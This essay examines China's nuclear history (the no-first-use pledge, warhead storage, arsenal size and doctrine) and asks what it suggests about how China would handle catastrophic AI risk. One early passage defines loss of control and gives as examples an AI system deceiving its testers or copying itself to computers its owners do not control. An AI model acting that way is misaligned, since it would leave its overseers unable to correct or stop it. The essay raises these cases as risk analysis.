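# China's nuclear restraint and what it suggests about its handling of catastrophic AI risk

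## The argument from nuclear restraint to AI caution

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and kept at most a few hundred warheads for the next half century, while the United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands during the Cold War. China also promised never to use nuclear weapons first. This changed in the 2020s in one respect: China now has the fastest-growing nuclear arsenal in the world. *The Bomb is Back* (Tong Zhao, 2026) cites US government assessments that the arsenal tripled between 2019 and 2025. Outsiders still disagree about the purpose of this buildup. China tested a missile in the Pacific in July 2026, its third such test since the 1980s, and *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (Perry World House, 2026) took the launch as a sign of how uncertain China's motives remain.

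China and the United States are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence. For people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, China's nuclear history is an obvious place to look for evidence of how its government handles a technology that can kill on a vast scale. Its small arsenal may have reflected a caution that will carry over to AI. Or China may simply have been too poor to build a larger one, a limit that no longer applies. A third possibility is that its leaders judged a small force to be enough for the threats they faced, and would judge differently as those threats changed.

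### How nuclear deterrence works

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. Between nuclear powers, this threat is vulnerable because the attacker may try to destroy the weapons needed to carry it out. Strategists call an opening nuclear attack a first strike, strikes on the other side's nuclear weapons counterforce, and the victim's retaliation with its remaining weapons a second strike. Deterrence therefore depends on how many usable warheads would remain after a first strike. Strategists call a force's ability to withstand such an attack its survivability.

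A small arsenal can be enough to deter an attack, though the margin is thin. Suppose a country owns 200 warheads and an attacker can destroy 95 percent of them before launch. Ten remain. If the attacker's missile defenses stop half of those, five get through, and the prospect of losing five cities would deter most governments. If better satellites and sensors let the attacker destroy 99 percent, two warheads remain and one gets through, or perhaps none. The country would then need 1,000 warheads to expect five to get through. These numbers are invented, but they show why a country that wants only to retaliate might still build more warheads when its opponent's sensors or defenses improve.

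Minimum deterrence means keeping only enough nuclear weapons to threaten unacceptable retaliation. Assured retaliation, a closely related strategy, depends on being able to strike back after absorbing a nuclear attack. *Modernizing Without Destabilizing* (Carnegie Endowment, 2020) argued that mobile missiles and submarines should be making China more confident that it could do this. On that view, China had little to gain from launch on warning, which means firing missiles after detecting an incoming attack but before it lands. Zhao writes that the Chinese military has been moving toward such a posture anyway, although many specialists think it raises the risk of a false alarm starting a war.

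### What could go wrong with AI

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass harm through misuse, accident or loss of control. Within months of ChatGPT's release, leading machine-learning scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024).

Misuse is the easiest of these dangers to picture. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon worries that AI could let individuals and small groups build biological or chemical weapons that once only states could build. Accidents become more likely when developers hurry. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences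 will grow as AI systems become more capable.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. A system might, for instance, deceive its testers or copy itself to computers its owners do not control. The most extreme case involves superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that an American superintelligence with aims of its own could disempower both the United States and China. Even an entirely selfish government therefore has a reason to avoid that outcome, provided it believes the danger is real and does not fear a rival's victory more.

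Here, a government counts as cautious with AI if it accepts slower progress or gives up some advantage to make a catastrophe less likely. Being concerned about the risk, or giving speeches about it, is not enough by itself.

### The inference and its rivals

Nobody seems to have argued at length from China's nuclear restraint to its conduct with AI. The argument is in the air, though, and different authors supply parts of it. Reconstructed, it goes like this:

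1. China showed restraint with nuclear weapons.
2. The restraint came from a lasting disposition of China's leaders or institutions.
3. That disposition applies to advanced AI.
4. So China will be cautious with AI.

The Chinese government asserts the first two premises outright. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the State Council Information Office claimed "the utmost restraint" in the size of the arsenal and traced China's arms control policy partly to a "cultural tradition of harmony". Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University gives a more scholarly version in *What is nuclear order?* (2026). Jiang writes that in China's strategic culture, nuclear weapons are political tools for deterring nuclear war and resisting blackmail, so a limited force was enough.

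The third premise has much less support. The 2025 white paper discusses both nuclear weapons and AI, and the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* notes that the 2025 chapter on emerging fields, including AI, has no equivalent in the white papers of 1995 and 2005. But covering both technologies in one document doesn't show that the government has the same attitude toward them.

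Others draw conclusions about AI from Chinese history without relying on China's small nuclear arsenal. In the podcast episode *Chinese AI*, the host of The Cognitive Revolution says a sober approach to AI is what one would expect from a country that is run by engineers and has revolutions in living memory. A 2023 article in Foreign Affairs drew the opposite lesson, that Beijing's haste for progress had invited disaster before and might do so again with AI. Chinese history is long enough to offer a precedent for most predictions, which is a reason to distrust any single precedent.

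The argument for opportunism starts from the same facts:

1. China kept its nuclear arsenal small while it lacked the means to compete, and it expanded the arsenal once it had them.
2. Both the restraint and the expansion came from a lasting disposition to seek advantage wherever China can afford to.
3. That disposition applies to advanced AI.
4. So China will recommend caution while it is behind in AI and drop it when it can lead.

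Zhao provides the best material for the first step. He quotes Mao Zedong's remark that there was little point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures", and he rejects the belief that China had some special wisdom about small arsenals. Asia Times describes the white paper as a case of Beijing pairing declared restraint with a rapidly growing force to shape its narrative. A contributor to the forum thread *What are the arguments that support China building AGI* applies the idea to AI, arguing that China is nowhere near deploying anything significant, so its calls for safe AI are "sour grapes" and require no sacrifice. The point about sacrifice is a good one, but it does not show that the calls are insincere, since a sincere government in China's position could make the same ones.

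The last reading treats restraint as conditional:

1. China showed nuclear restraint while its threats, means and relative position favored restraint, and it loosened some of that restraint as they changed.
2. The changes came from a recurring calculation about security and cost.
3. The same kind of calculation will govern advanced AI.
4. So China will be cautious with AI in some circumstances and not in others.

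Both this and opportunism predict a bigger arsenal in a richer China, so they are easy to confuse. If China builds because its retaliatory force is in danger, reducing the danger should slow the building, whereas reassurance will achieve nothing if China builds because it can. Some recent evidence fits the first motive. Chinese military researchers fear that American AI could help find and strike China's missiles, according to a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies reported in Stanciuc (2026), *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. That is the move from 95 to 99 percent in the example above. Zhao, however, argues that Chinese leaders have strengthened their strategic forces less in response to concrete failures of deterrence than because they believe looking weak invites American pressure. A buildup driven by that belief has no obvious stopping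 point.

China's no-first-use pledge is hard to explain by a lack of money alone. The Center for Global Security Research finds in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) that China still appears to follow the pledge in doctrine and operations, well after its poverty ended. But the Center also thinks Chinese leaders would likely consider abandoning the pledge, so this restraint may be conditional.

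Past forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal are a reason to be modest about predicting its policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) recounts how analysts in the mid-1990s, reading Chinese strategists who wanted options for limited nuclear war, projected a larger and more varied arsenal and a possible revision of the no-first-use policy. The arsenal then stayed small for more than twenty years, but it grew soon afterward, so anyone who had concluded that it would always stay small was also wrong. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on racing toward superintelligence, compares AI and nuclear policy only in passing, to say that Chinese policy in such a race, like many states' nuclear policies, is hard to predict.

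China could also be cautious about AI for reasons unrelated to its nuclear restraint. Victor Shih, who studies Chinese elite politics, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the Communist Party wants brakes on AI because it fears someone will use the technology to usurp its power.

### Five kinds of restraint

"Restraint" in the first premise covers declining to acquire a weapon, keeping few of them, keeping them at low readiness, not using them, and refusing to pass them to others. A state can do one of these without the rest, as China did.

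| Kind of restraint | China and nuclear weapons | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| In acquiring | None: it built atomic and then hydrogen bombs | Not training a model whose dangers its developers cannot yet manage |
| In number | Strong for decades, much weaker in the 2020s | Weak: copies of a model are cheap |
| In readiness | Long relaxed, now moving toward launch on warning | Testing before release; keeping people able to stop a running system |
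| In use | The no-first-use pledge still stands | Not using AI to attack or coerce |
| In passing to others | Mixed: no weapons stationed abroad, but help to Pakistan's program | Not publishing the weights of a dangerous model |

The table poses a problem for the argument from restraint to caution. China's reputation for restraint rests on the size of its arsenal and its policy on using it. Much of the danger in AI arises earlier, when a developer builds and first runs a system that may not stay under control, so the closest nuclear counterpart is the decision to acquire the bomb. China showed no restraint in that decision. Zhao notes that lavish spending on the bomb continued through the Great Leap Forward, while at least 30 million people starved, and that the program reportedly took more than half of the defense research budget between 1965 and 1979. The State Council Information Office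 maintains that nuclear threats and blackmail compelled China to build the weapon. Even if that explanation is entirely correct, it is discouraging, because a government that felt equally threatened by a rival's AI could reason the same way.

The argument is stronger when it rests on low readiness, which gives leaders time and so keeps people in charge of the decision. Jiang (2026) reports in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that some Chinese experts apply this reasoning to AI in nuclear command. They hold that no first use simplifies the command system and eases time pressure. A state that will not fire first, and trusts its missiles to survive, has little need for a machine that decides in minutes. Launch on warning weakens that protection. The reasoning is sound, but it covers only the use of AI around nuclear weapons, a much narrower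 matter than whether a Chinese company should release its next model.

Declared restraint in use can also differ from actual practice. Adam Mount (2024) suggests that American leaders might find it easier, and more consequential, to practice no first use than to declare it, since they could change guidance and force posture without an announcement. A government can also declare restraint without practicing it, as easily with AI principles as with nuclear ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country that is ahead in AI, in this case the United States, could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to trample them. A country could keep that promise and still lose control of the AI system that gave it the advantage.

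The encyclopedia article *Nuclear weapons of China* describes Chinese aid as instrumental to Pakistan's nuclear program. The AI counterpart to passing weapons on is releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot take the model back, so any restraint has to come before release.

### Why it matters who leads

In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' coming meeting. A common American argument for developing AI quickly is that the United States must stay ahead because a Chinese lead would be worse. Whether it would be worse for safety depends partly on how careful China would be if it led.

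Writers on AI risk disagree about that. *How Good Would a CCP-Dominated AI Future Be?* predicts that a Chinese lead would mean less effort to prevent an AI takeover, because fewer people in China grasp the danger and because the lead would probably be narrow, with both countries racing recklessly. Its one counterpoint is that state control might reduce racing among Chinese developers. *China Won't Win the AI Race* starts from Shih's remarks about brakes and is ambivalent. The Party's obsession with keeping power might make it quicker to stop a rogue system, but frightened officials might hide the problem from their superiors, as at Chernobyl. Neither essay uses the nuclear record, which at least shows what China did over sixty years with a weapon it already had, though China was never ahead in that time.

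The leader's willingness to stop matters a great deal when somebody has to decide whether to build a superintelligence. Some would say it hardly matters who the leader is, because humans might not control such a system once it exists. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asks whether humans would remain in control at all, and compares people speculating about what a superintelligence could do to nuclear deterrence with gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

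The three readings also have different implications for US policy. If Chinese caution is a settled disposition, the United States can slow its AI development without demanding much in return. If it is a pose, the United States can rely on an agreement only as far as inspectors can verify compliance. If it is conditional, it depends partly on American policy, and a measure meant to keep China behind could give Chinese leaders a reason to take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

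## The no-first-use pledge and how far it binds

On October 16, 1964, the day of its first atomic test, China pledged in the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) that it would not use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". The statement's Cold War rhetoric is dated, but Chinese leaders have repeated the pledge ever since. *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks* (Mount, 2024) describes it as the most restrictive declared policy of any nuclear-armed state. Poverty alone does not explain the pledge, so the case for Chinese caution depends a good deal on how far the pledge binds China.

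### What China has promised

In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China's State Council Information Office reaffirmed "no-first-use of nuclear weapons at any time and under any circumstances". The Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same words in April 2026 in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, China's report to a review conference of the treaty. The 1968 treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and commits its other members to do without the weapons. The ministry pointed out that none of the other four nuclear-weapon states has made such a pledge.

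China makes a broader promise to countries without nuclear weapons. It says it will never use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against them under any circumstances. The promise also covers nuclear-weapon-free zones, which are regions such as Latin America whose governments have agreed by treaty to keep the weapons out.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024), says that China has promised since October 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first or against countries that don't have them. But in the 1964 statement, China committed itself only to no first use. It addressed countries without nuclear weapons later in the text, as part of an agreement that it wanted all the nuclear powers to sign.

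It is also unclear which countries count as being without nuclear weapons. Japan has none, but the United States has promised to defend it, with American nuclear weapons if necessary. Mount notes that China has never publicly said whether its own promise covers such allies. He doubts that it covers American conventional forces operating inside a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

A no-first-use pledge limits only the use of nuclear weapons, so a country with ten thousand warheads on high alert could still honor one. China also claims to keep a "minimum" force and to avoid an arms race, but Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) observe in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that it has never defined either term.

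### Offers of a mutual pledge

From the start, China has tried to get other nuclear powers to join its pledge. In 1964 it proposed a world summit at which the nuclear powers would promise not to use the weapons against each other or anyone else. In January 1994, as the State Council Information Office recounts, it sent the other four recognized nuclear states a draft treaty on mutual no first use. That year China and Russia pledged not to use nuclear weapons first against each other and not to aim strategic weapons at each other. The United States agreed only to the part about aiming, in 1998, and all five states made a joint statement on targeting in 2000. Promises about targeting are friendly gestures, but crews can restore a missile's target quickly and outsiders have no way to check.

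Chinese diplomats revived the treaty idea in August 2023, according to Liang (2024) in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, and the Foreign Ministry drafted terms in July 2024. Each party would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against another party. The treaty would last indefinitely, allow no reservations and include no inspections. A party could withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its "supreme interests". The Non-Proliferation Treaty has nearly the same exit clause, so the clause itself gives no reason for suspicion. But that treaty requires three months' notice, and the Chinese terms include no notice period.

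American officials were unimpressed. In a 2024 Arms Control Today interview, *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, Assistant Secretary of State Mallory Stewart wondered how China could have a no-first-use policy "if you just declare it" while everything it was developing seemed inconsistent with one. A State Department official told The Washington Times (2024) that the July proposal looked like an attempt to "deflect responsibility" for China's unwillingness to hold serious talks, since China had suspended its arms control consultations with the United States.

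China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, renewed the call for no first use in 2026 (*Remarks by China H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian*). The idea also has support elsewhere. *President of the NPT Review Conference responds to push for NFU* (2026), from the British disarmament group Salisbury CND, reports that the president of that year's conference put a call for all nuclear-weapon states to declare no first use into the initial draft of the outcome document, which is a starting point for negotiation.

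China risks little by offering a mutual no-first-use pledge. Mount reports that many American analysts think the United States might need to use nuclear weapons first to make up for weaker conventional forces in a particular region, and that allies, including some in Asia, lobbied the Biden administration against giving up that option. A mutual pledge would require the United States to give it up. China says it already did so in 1964, and it would be fighting close to home. Beijing could therefore expect the United States to refuse, so making the offer is weak evidence of sincerity.

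### Hard cases

China's no-first-use pledge applies under any circumstances, but American specialists have identified several hard cases in which an enemy does China grave harm without using a nuclear weapon. Mount lists attacks on nuclear command posts or early-warning sensors, on units that may have both nuclear and conventional missiles, and on military or civilian assets of national importance. He also includes the occupation of territory that China claims and mass killing by non-nuclear means.

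Accurate conventional missiles might destroy China's nuclear launchers one after another, and if China kept its no-first-use pledge, it would have to accept the loss of its deterrent. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said privately in the past that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons in this situation.

Cunningham and Fravel (2015) interviewed specialists in Beijing for *Assuring Assured Retaliation* and found them less definite. Some thought that China might respond with nuclear weapons to a non-nuclear attack that had similar effects to a nuclear one, for instance if it spread radiation or destroyed China's ability to retaliate. Others were unsure, especially about attacks on command posts, some of which matter more for retaliation than others. Interviewees also indicated that the government had already decided what it would do and did not intend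 to announce it.

In its 2024 and 2025 reports to Congress, cited by Kristensen and colleagues, the Pentagon similarly judged that China could consider a nuclear strike after a non-nuclear attack that threatened the viability of its nuclear forces or their command system, or that "approximates the strategic effects of a nuclear strike". A congressional commission had used almost the same words in 2023, so the agreement between these documents is weaker support than it looks. On any ordinary reading, a nuclear response to such an attack would be first use, however strong the provocation.

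Losing a war over Taiwan would test the pledge more severely. The Pentagon wrote in 2024 that Beijing "probably would consider nuclear first use" if a conventional defeat there gravely threatened the survival of Communist Party rule. The 2025 report was much shorter. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, explains that the Pentagon changed the format to focus on new information, so omitting an older judgment does not necessarily mean the Pentagon has withdrawn it.

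An Atlantic Council war-game study also found that a Taiwan crisis could provoke Chinese first use if it came close to threatening the existence of Xi Jinping's regime. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a 2032 scenario in which Chinese troops hold a precarious foothold on the island, their reinforcements have been lost to American and Taiwanese resistance, and Xi cannot credibly claim victory. A scenario that leaves Xi no way out will tend to produce desperate choices, so the game is better evidence that analysts can imagine Chinese first use than that it is likely.

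Lieggi argued in *Going Beyond the Stir*, an analysis from the 2000s, that using nuclear weapons first would not rescue a failing invasion of Taiwan. China's leaders could not predict how far the United States would retaliate, their own government might well collapse, and they would lose Taiwan either way. The argument still has force, but it assumes leaders would be calm enough to follow it. China also now has more kinds of nuclear weapons, and its leaders might see a small strike as less suicidal than a large one.

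Launch on warning is harder to classify. If China fires while American nuclear missiles are still in the air, no warhead has exploded yet, but most people would say the United States used nuclear weapons first. The Chinese military calls this an "early warning counterstrike", but Cunningham and Fravel classed it as a first-use posture. The State Council Information Office describes China's defense policy as "striking only after being attacked", which leaves open whether an attack begins at launch or at impact.

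After a false alarm, China could start a nuclear war while believing it was keeping its no-first-use pledge. Even accurate sensors may not show whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear warhead, so a Chinese leader could also break the pledge in good faith by mistaking a conventional strike for a nuclear one.

### Deliberate ambiguity

Cunningham and Fravel think China is deliberately vague about some of the pledge's limits. They drew on Chinese military texts, more than sixty articles from a journal of the Academy of Military Science, and their own interviews, though they could not interview planners or operators from the missile force. In their account, China wants to keep its pledge and a fairly small arsenal while discouraging conventional attacks on its missiles. The vagueness gives China some of the benefit of threatening first use without making the threat, because US leaders have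 to think harder about ordering such an attack if they cannot be sure that China would hold back its nuclear weapons afterward.

The ambiguity grew out of a debate in the mid-2000s. Chinese strategists worried that in a war over Taiwan the United States might use conventional weapons to attack China's nuclear bases or other strategic targets, such as the Three Gorges Dam. A 2004 manual for the missile force listed publicly lowering the nuclear threshold as one way to deter such attacks. The leadership kept the pledge, but foreign analysts had followed the debate closely. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, written by strategists at the Academy of Military Science, says that letting people "speak with different voices" can sometimes deter better than having everyone say the same thing.

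In July 2005 Major General Zhu Chenghu, a dean at China's National Defense University, told foreign reporters that if the Americans fired on Chinese territory in a war over Taiwan, "I think we will have to respond with nuclear weapons". He reportedly added that China was prepared to lose every city east of Xi'an and that hundreds of American cities would be destroyed too. The Foreign Ministry called these his personal views, and the foreign minister said that the no-first-use policy would not change.

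Lieggi points out that Zhu had no role in making nuclear policy, which is a good reason not to treat his outburst as doctrine. Still, an unofficial threat followed by an official denial is roughly what one would expect if China does let different people say different things, or if a general simply talked too much.

The same difficulty came up in 2013, when the government left the pledge out of its defense white paper. The nuclear analyst James Acton asked in the New York Times whether China was changing its position, and Fravel replied in the Diplomat that it was not, or not yet. The pledge soon returned, and no change of policy followed the omission. *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control* (Federation of American Scientists, 2019) found that the nuclear passages of the 2019 defense white paper, including the pledge, largely repeated those of 2015. The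 2019 wording, reprinted in *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (NPT Briefing Book, 2026), is nearly identical to the current one.

Cunningham and Fravel warn that ambiguity about the pledge could backfire. American officials who suspect that China would drop its pledge in a crisis have more reason to prepare to destroy Chinese missiles early, and those preparations threaten the force that China is trying to protect. With some exceptions, the Chinese strategists they studied were not worried that anyone would mistake ambiguity for preparation to strike first. That seems complacent, because when a government promises something under any circumstances and then encourages doubt about a few of them, others can reasonably wonder about the rest.

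### Warheads, orders and alert stages

A government's promise is more believable when the government also does something it would avoid if it planned to break the promise. Political scientists call this a costly signal, and pledges about AI need one as much as nuclear pledges do.

The way China has stored its warheads is the best candidate for a costly signal in the nuclear case. For decades it kept them at a central site for each missile base. Before a strike, regiments would have had to distribute them to launch units and fit them to the missiles. Mount calls this a costly signal because it made the weapons slower to launch and less likely to survive an attack.

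Kristensen and colleagues believe that China still stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, in regional depots and a hardened central facility in the Qinling mountains. But a few land-based missiles might carry warheads during exercises, and some US officials say that submarines on patrol carry them, though nobody has confirmed it. The Pentagon thinks that China now keeps part of its force at a higher state of readiness.

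The Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi and the Party command the armed forces, controls the release of the warheads and any order to fire. The Foreign Ministry describes the peacetime condition as a "moderate level of alert", which the commission raises when China comes under nuclear threat. Outside analysts have reconstructed six stages:

1. Standing war preparedness, the everyday condition.
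2. Class 3 alert: missile bases speed up their launch preparations and tighten security.
3. Class 2 alert: the bases, with their air defenses and ground crews, go to maximum readiness.
4. Class 1 alert: designated base commanders receive authority to launch, but only once a formal order arrives.
5. Preparatory order: mobile units go to their launch sites and silo crews make the final preparations, on a precise timetable.
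6. Formal order: the commission authorizes the launch.

This protects well against a rogue commander or a peacetime accident, but much less well against a decision by China's leaders to strike first. The same six stages could lead to a first strike, and none of them requires that a nuclear weapon has already exploded in China.

Storing warheads apart from missiles in peacetime may also matter less than it seems. Kristensen and colleagues expect any nuclear attack on China to follow a period of tension, and perhaps conventional war, that would give crews time to fit the warheads. If so, separate storage has reduced China's security less than Mount suggests. The pledge would matter most if China were losing a war over Taiwan, and by then the warheads would probably already be on the missiles.

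China had other reasons to store its warheads apart from its missiles. Lieggi traces the practice to technical limits, since the old liquid-fueled missiles had to stand unfueled and without warheads. The Party may also distrust its own officers. Kristensen and colleagues think that, after Xi's recent purges of the missile force, the leadership is unlikely to hand warheads over to the military in normal times. Separate storage is real restraint, because it keeps the forces less ready to launch, but it is hard to say how much of that restraint comes from the pledge.

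Doctrine is somewhat better evidence. Cunningham and Fravel found that Chinese military texts published between 1987 and 2013 describe only one kind of nuclear campaign, a counterstrike after a nuclear attack on China. Some of these texts had limited circulation, so the military was not writing them just to reassure foreigners. An army that expected to strike first would presumably need to tell its officers how, though it might well keep those plans even more secret.

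### How much the pledge is worth

Admiral Charles Richard, then the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2020, "I could drive a truck through that no first use policy." The pledge is a statement of intent, which inspectors cannot verify. A Chinese leader could abandon it quickly and in secret, and would be most tempted to do so in the kind of war where it mattered. Mount expects military planners on both sides to keep preparing for the other to strike first, whatever either government declares.

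Outsiders cannot verify the pledge, and China's secrecy makes it harder for them to judge whether to trust it. The Foreign Ministry calls the pledge "the most practical measure of transparency", but the government has never published the size of its arsenal. The Arms Control Association, in *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025), found that the November white paper revealed little about the reasons for the buildup.

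Defenders of the pledge can point out that every Chinese leader from Mao to Xi has upheld it, over more than sixty years. Lieggi adds that it served China's interests by letting the country avoid the expense of an arsenal for fighting a nuclear war and claim the moral high ground. People usually keep promises that suit them, so this makes the pledge more credible, but only while it still suits China.

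Pan Zhenqiang, a former Chinese general, wrote in 2018 that to abandon no first use, China "would need to greatly expand its nuclear arsenal". China has since been expanding it, so the arsenal's size is no longer proof that China is unable to break its pledge. The expansion does not show that China intends to strike first, and Kristensen and colleagues see little evidence that the government has departed from its policy. They suggest that a more secure arsenal could make Chinese leaders less likely to overreact in a crisis. Mount is more worried. He thinks that the larger force, together with launch on warning and smaller warheads for regional war, would imply a fundamental shift in Chinese strategic culture.

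China's sixty-year record of keeping the pledge is also weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The United States has never made such a pledge, yet Mount reports that most of its defense officials regard first use as virtually unthinkable. China's pledge came closest to being tested in 1969, when Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border and Chinese leaders feared a Soviet nuclear attack. But China had few nuclear weapons at the time, and using one would have invited its own destruction.

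China has never fought a nuclear power in a war that threatened to bring down the Party. The record shows that successive Chinese leaders thought the pledge worth repeating and, at least in peacetime, kept their forces in a condition consistent with it. It is much weaker evidence of what a Chinese leader would do while losing such a war.

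## Why China kept a small arsenal for half a century

No war has tested China's no-first-use pledge, but outsiders have been estimating the size of its arsenal for decades. In 1985 China had perhaps 151 warheads, roughly half as many as Britain or France, while the American and Soviet arsenals were each more than fifty times larger than China's. By the late 2000s the estimate had fallen to about 120. The political scientists Fravel and Medeiros, who compiled these figures in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), asked why a country with such powerful enemies had accepted such a small and vulnerable force. The answer bears on the second premise of the argument for Chinese caution, that the restraint came from a lasting disposition of China's leaders or institutions.

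### From the decision to the hydrogen bomb

China's leaders decided to build nuclear weapons in January 1955. In *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026), the nuclear physicist Hui Zhang traces the decision to the nuclear threats the leaders felt China had faced in the Korean War and in crises over Taiwan. Mao had said in 1950 that China had no atomic bombs and, if the Americans used theirs, could only let them. In a 1956 speech he said that a country needed the bomb if it did not want to be bullied.

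The Soviet Union at first helped China develop nuclear weapons. Christopher Ford (2024), in *Nuclear Posture and Nuclear Posturing*, describes an agreement of October 1957 under which Moscow would supply a missile, technical details of nuclear weapons and a prototype atomic bomb. In June 1959 the Soviets refused to hand over the prototype, and in August 1960 they withdrew their experts. The Chinese named their bomb effort Project 596, after the year and month of the refusal.

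A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and China had planned to make both. *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (Hui Zhang, 2017) draws on Chinese sources to describe the effort. In late 1959, as Soviet help was declining, the ministry in charge hurried construction of the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou so that Chinese engineers could learn as much as possible before the Soviet experts left. It then suspended work on its first plutonium reactor to prioritize Lanzhou. The Soviets had also refused to explain how to make uranium hexafluoride, the gas the plant would enrich. Chinese engineers worked out a simpler method and made 18.5 tons of it in a pilot facility whose main equipment was two stoves, each two meters high.

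The Lanzhou plant produced China's first weapon-grade uranium in January 1964. A workshop finished the first bomb core in May, and China tested the bomb in October, less than ten years after deciding to build one. It tested a hydrogen bomb 32 months later, on June 17, 1967. The United States took more than seven years to make the same step.

That speed required the attention of China's top leaders. Sun Xiangli, a researcher at China's nuclear weapons academy, explains in Li and Zhao's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016) that a special committee ran the program from December 1962. Premier Zhou Enlai chaired it, and its other members were seven vice premiers and seven officials of ministerial rank. China's leaders were able to concentrate the country's resources on a weapon they wanted, so the arsenal must have stayed small for other reasons.

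### A force aimed at Moscow

Zhou said as early as 1957 that the force "should not be large". In 1965 his committee approved a plan for four types of missile in eight years, to counter both superpowers. Zhang lists the targets. The DF-2A was for the Soviet Far East and American bases in South Korea and Taiwan. The DF-3 could reach Soviet cities and American bases in Japan and the Philippines. The DF-4 was for Moscow and the bomber base on Guam, and the DF-5 was for the continental United States.

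After the border clashes of 1969, the Soviet Union became the main threat, Mao began his opening to the United States, and the missile program shifted toward Soviet targets. Engineers rushed the DF-3's warhead into production before its proof test. The military proposed tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion. Zhao recounts that Mao also oversaw the drafting of a directive for the army to prepare for an early war, a large war and a nuclear war.

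China was already scattering its nuclear plants among the mountains of the interior to protect them from attack when, in 1967, it began digging a plutonium complex into a mountain near Chongqing. When that went slowly, it ordered another at Guangyuan, which had a working reactor by the end of 1973. Zhang reports in *The History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in China* that China had roughly tripled its output of highly enriched uranium by the end of the decade.

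China's missile force grew slowly. Before the 1980s China had only tens of DF-3s and DF-4s. Crews kept most of them in caves and would have had to roll them out, stand them up and fill them with liquid fuel before firing. The DF-5 entered service in 1981, and in 1992 China reportedly had four. China's single missile submarine never went on a deterrent patrol before its refit in the mid-1990s. China also had no system for detecting an incoming missile attack.

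In the 1980s China stopped making material for bombs. The Lanzhou enrichment plant switched to civilian or naval fuel around 1980, both plutonium reactors had closed by November 1986, and the second enrichment plant stopped producing for weapons in 1987. The government has never announced any of this. Zhang writes that leaders judged the force sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities. The force had almost no capacity to retaliate against the United States, but by then the United States was nearly an ally.

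Deng Xiaoping, who led the country after Mao, made other cuts. In Zhao's account, Deng and like-minded officials ended work on two tactical warheads. They also decided not to deploy a neutron bomb, a low-yield weapon that kills mainly by radiation, after China's scientists developed one in 1988. The government did not provide enough money to ensure the DF-5 could reliably reach the United States. In 1985 Deng told the military to be patient.

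China continued its weapons research, however. It had begun a campaign to develop a second generation of warheads in the late 1970s, according to the Arms Control Association's *September 2026 Books of Note* (2026). China also made its existing force harder to destroy. In 1995 it finished a network of deep tunnels where the missile force could move, shelter and prepare to launch (Xia, *China's Nuclear Doctrine*, 2016). In the 2000s it added new solid-fueled missiles carried on trucks. In 2009 it still had only an estimated 121 to 160 deployed warheads. The arsenal grew substantially only after 2011, by which time the United States had become China's main adversary.

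### What to call the strategy

Most specialists have described China's nuclear posture as minimum deterrence, but Fravel and Medeiros think assured retaliation fits better. In American usage, minimum deterrence also implies aiming only at cities and settling on a number of weapons. But China's military texts include enemy forces and bases, as well as cities, among the targets for retaliation, and its leaders never committed to a number.

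The distinction affects what one should expect. A country that wants assured retaliation could go from a hundred warheads to a thousand without changing its strategy, as its enemy's sensors and defenses improved.

Li Bin, a physicist at Tsinghua University, prefers a third description, countering nuclear coercion. In Li and Zhao, he starts from the Western distinction between deterrence and compellence (using a threat to make an opponent act). He doubts that the two can be separated in a real conflict. Suppose a country seizes some of its neighbor's land with conventional weapons, then threatens a nuclear strike if the neighbor tries to take it back. The last step alone is deterrence, but over the whole episode the invader is compelling its neighbor to accept an occupation.

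Chinese strategists distrusted the word "deterrence." The Chinese term, *weishe*, combines overwhelming force with intimidation, and Fravel and Medeiros could not find it in Mao's selected military works. Until 1996 China publicly opposed "nuclear deterrence" while owning missiles meant to deter attack. Some of this was probably hypocrisy, but China's leaders did see deterrence as something bullies did, and their own bomb as protection from it.

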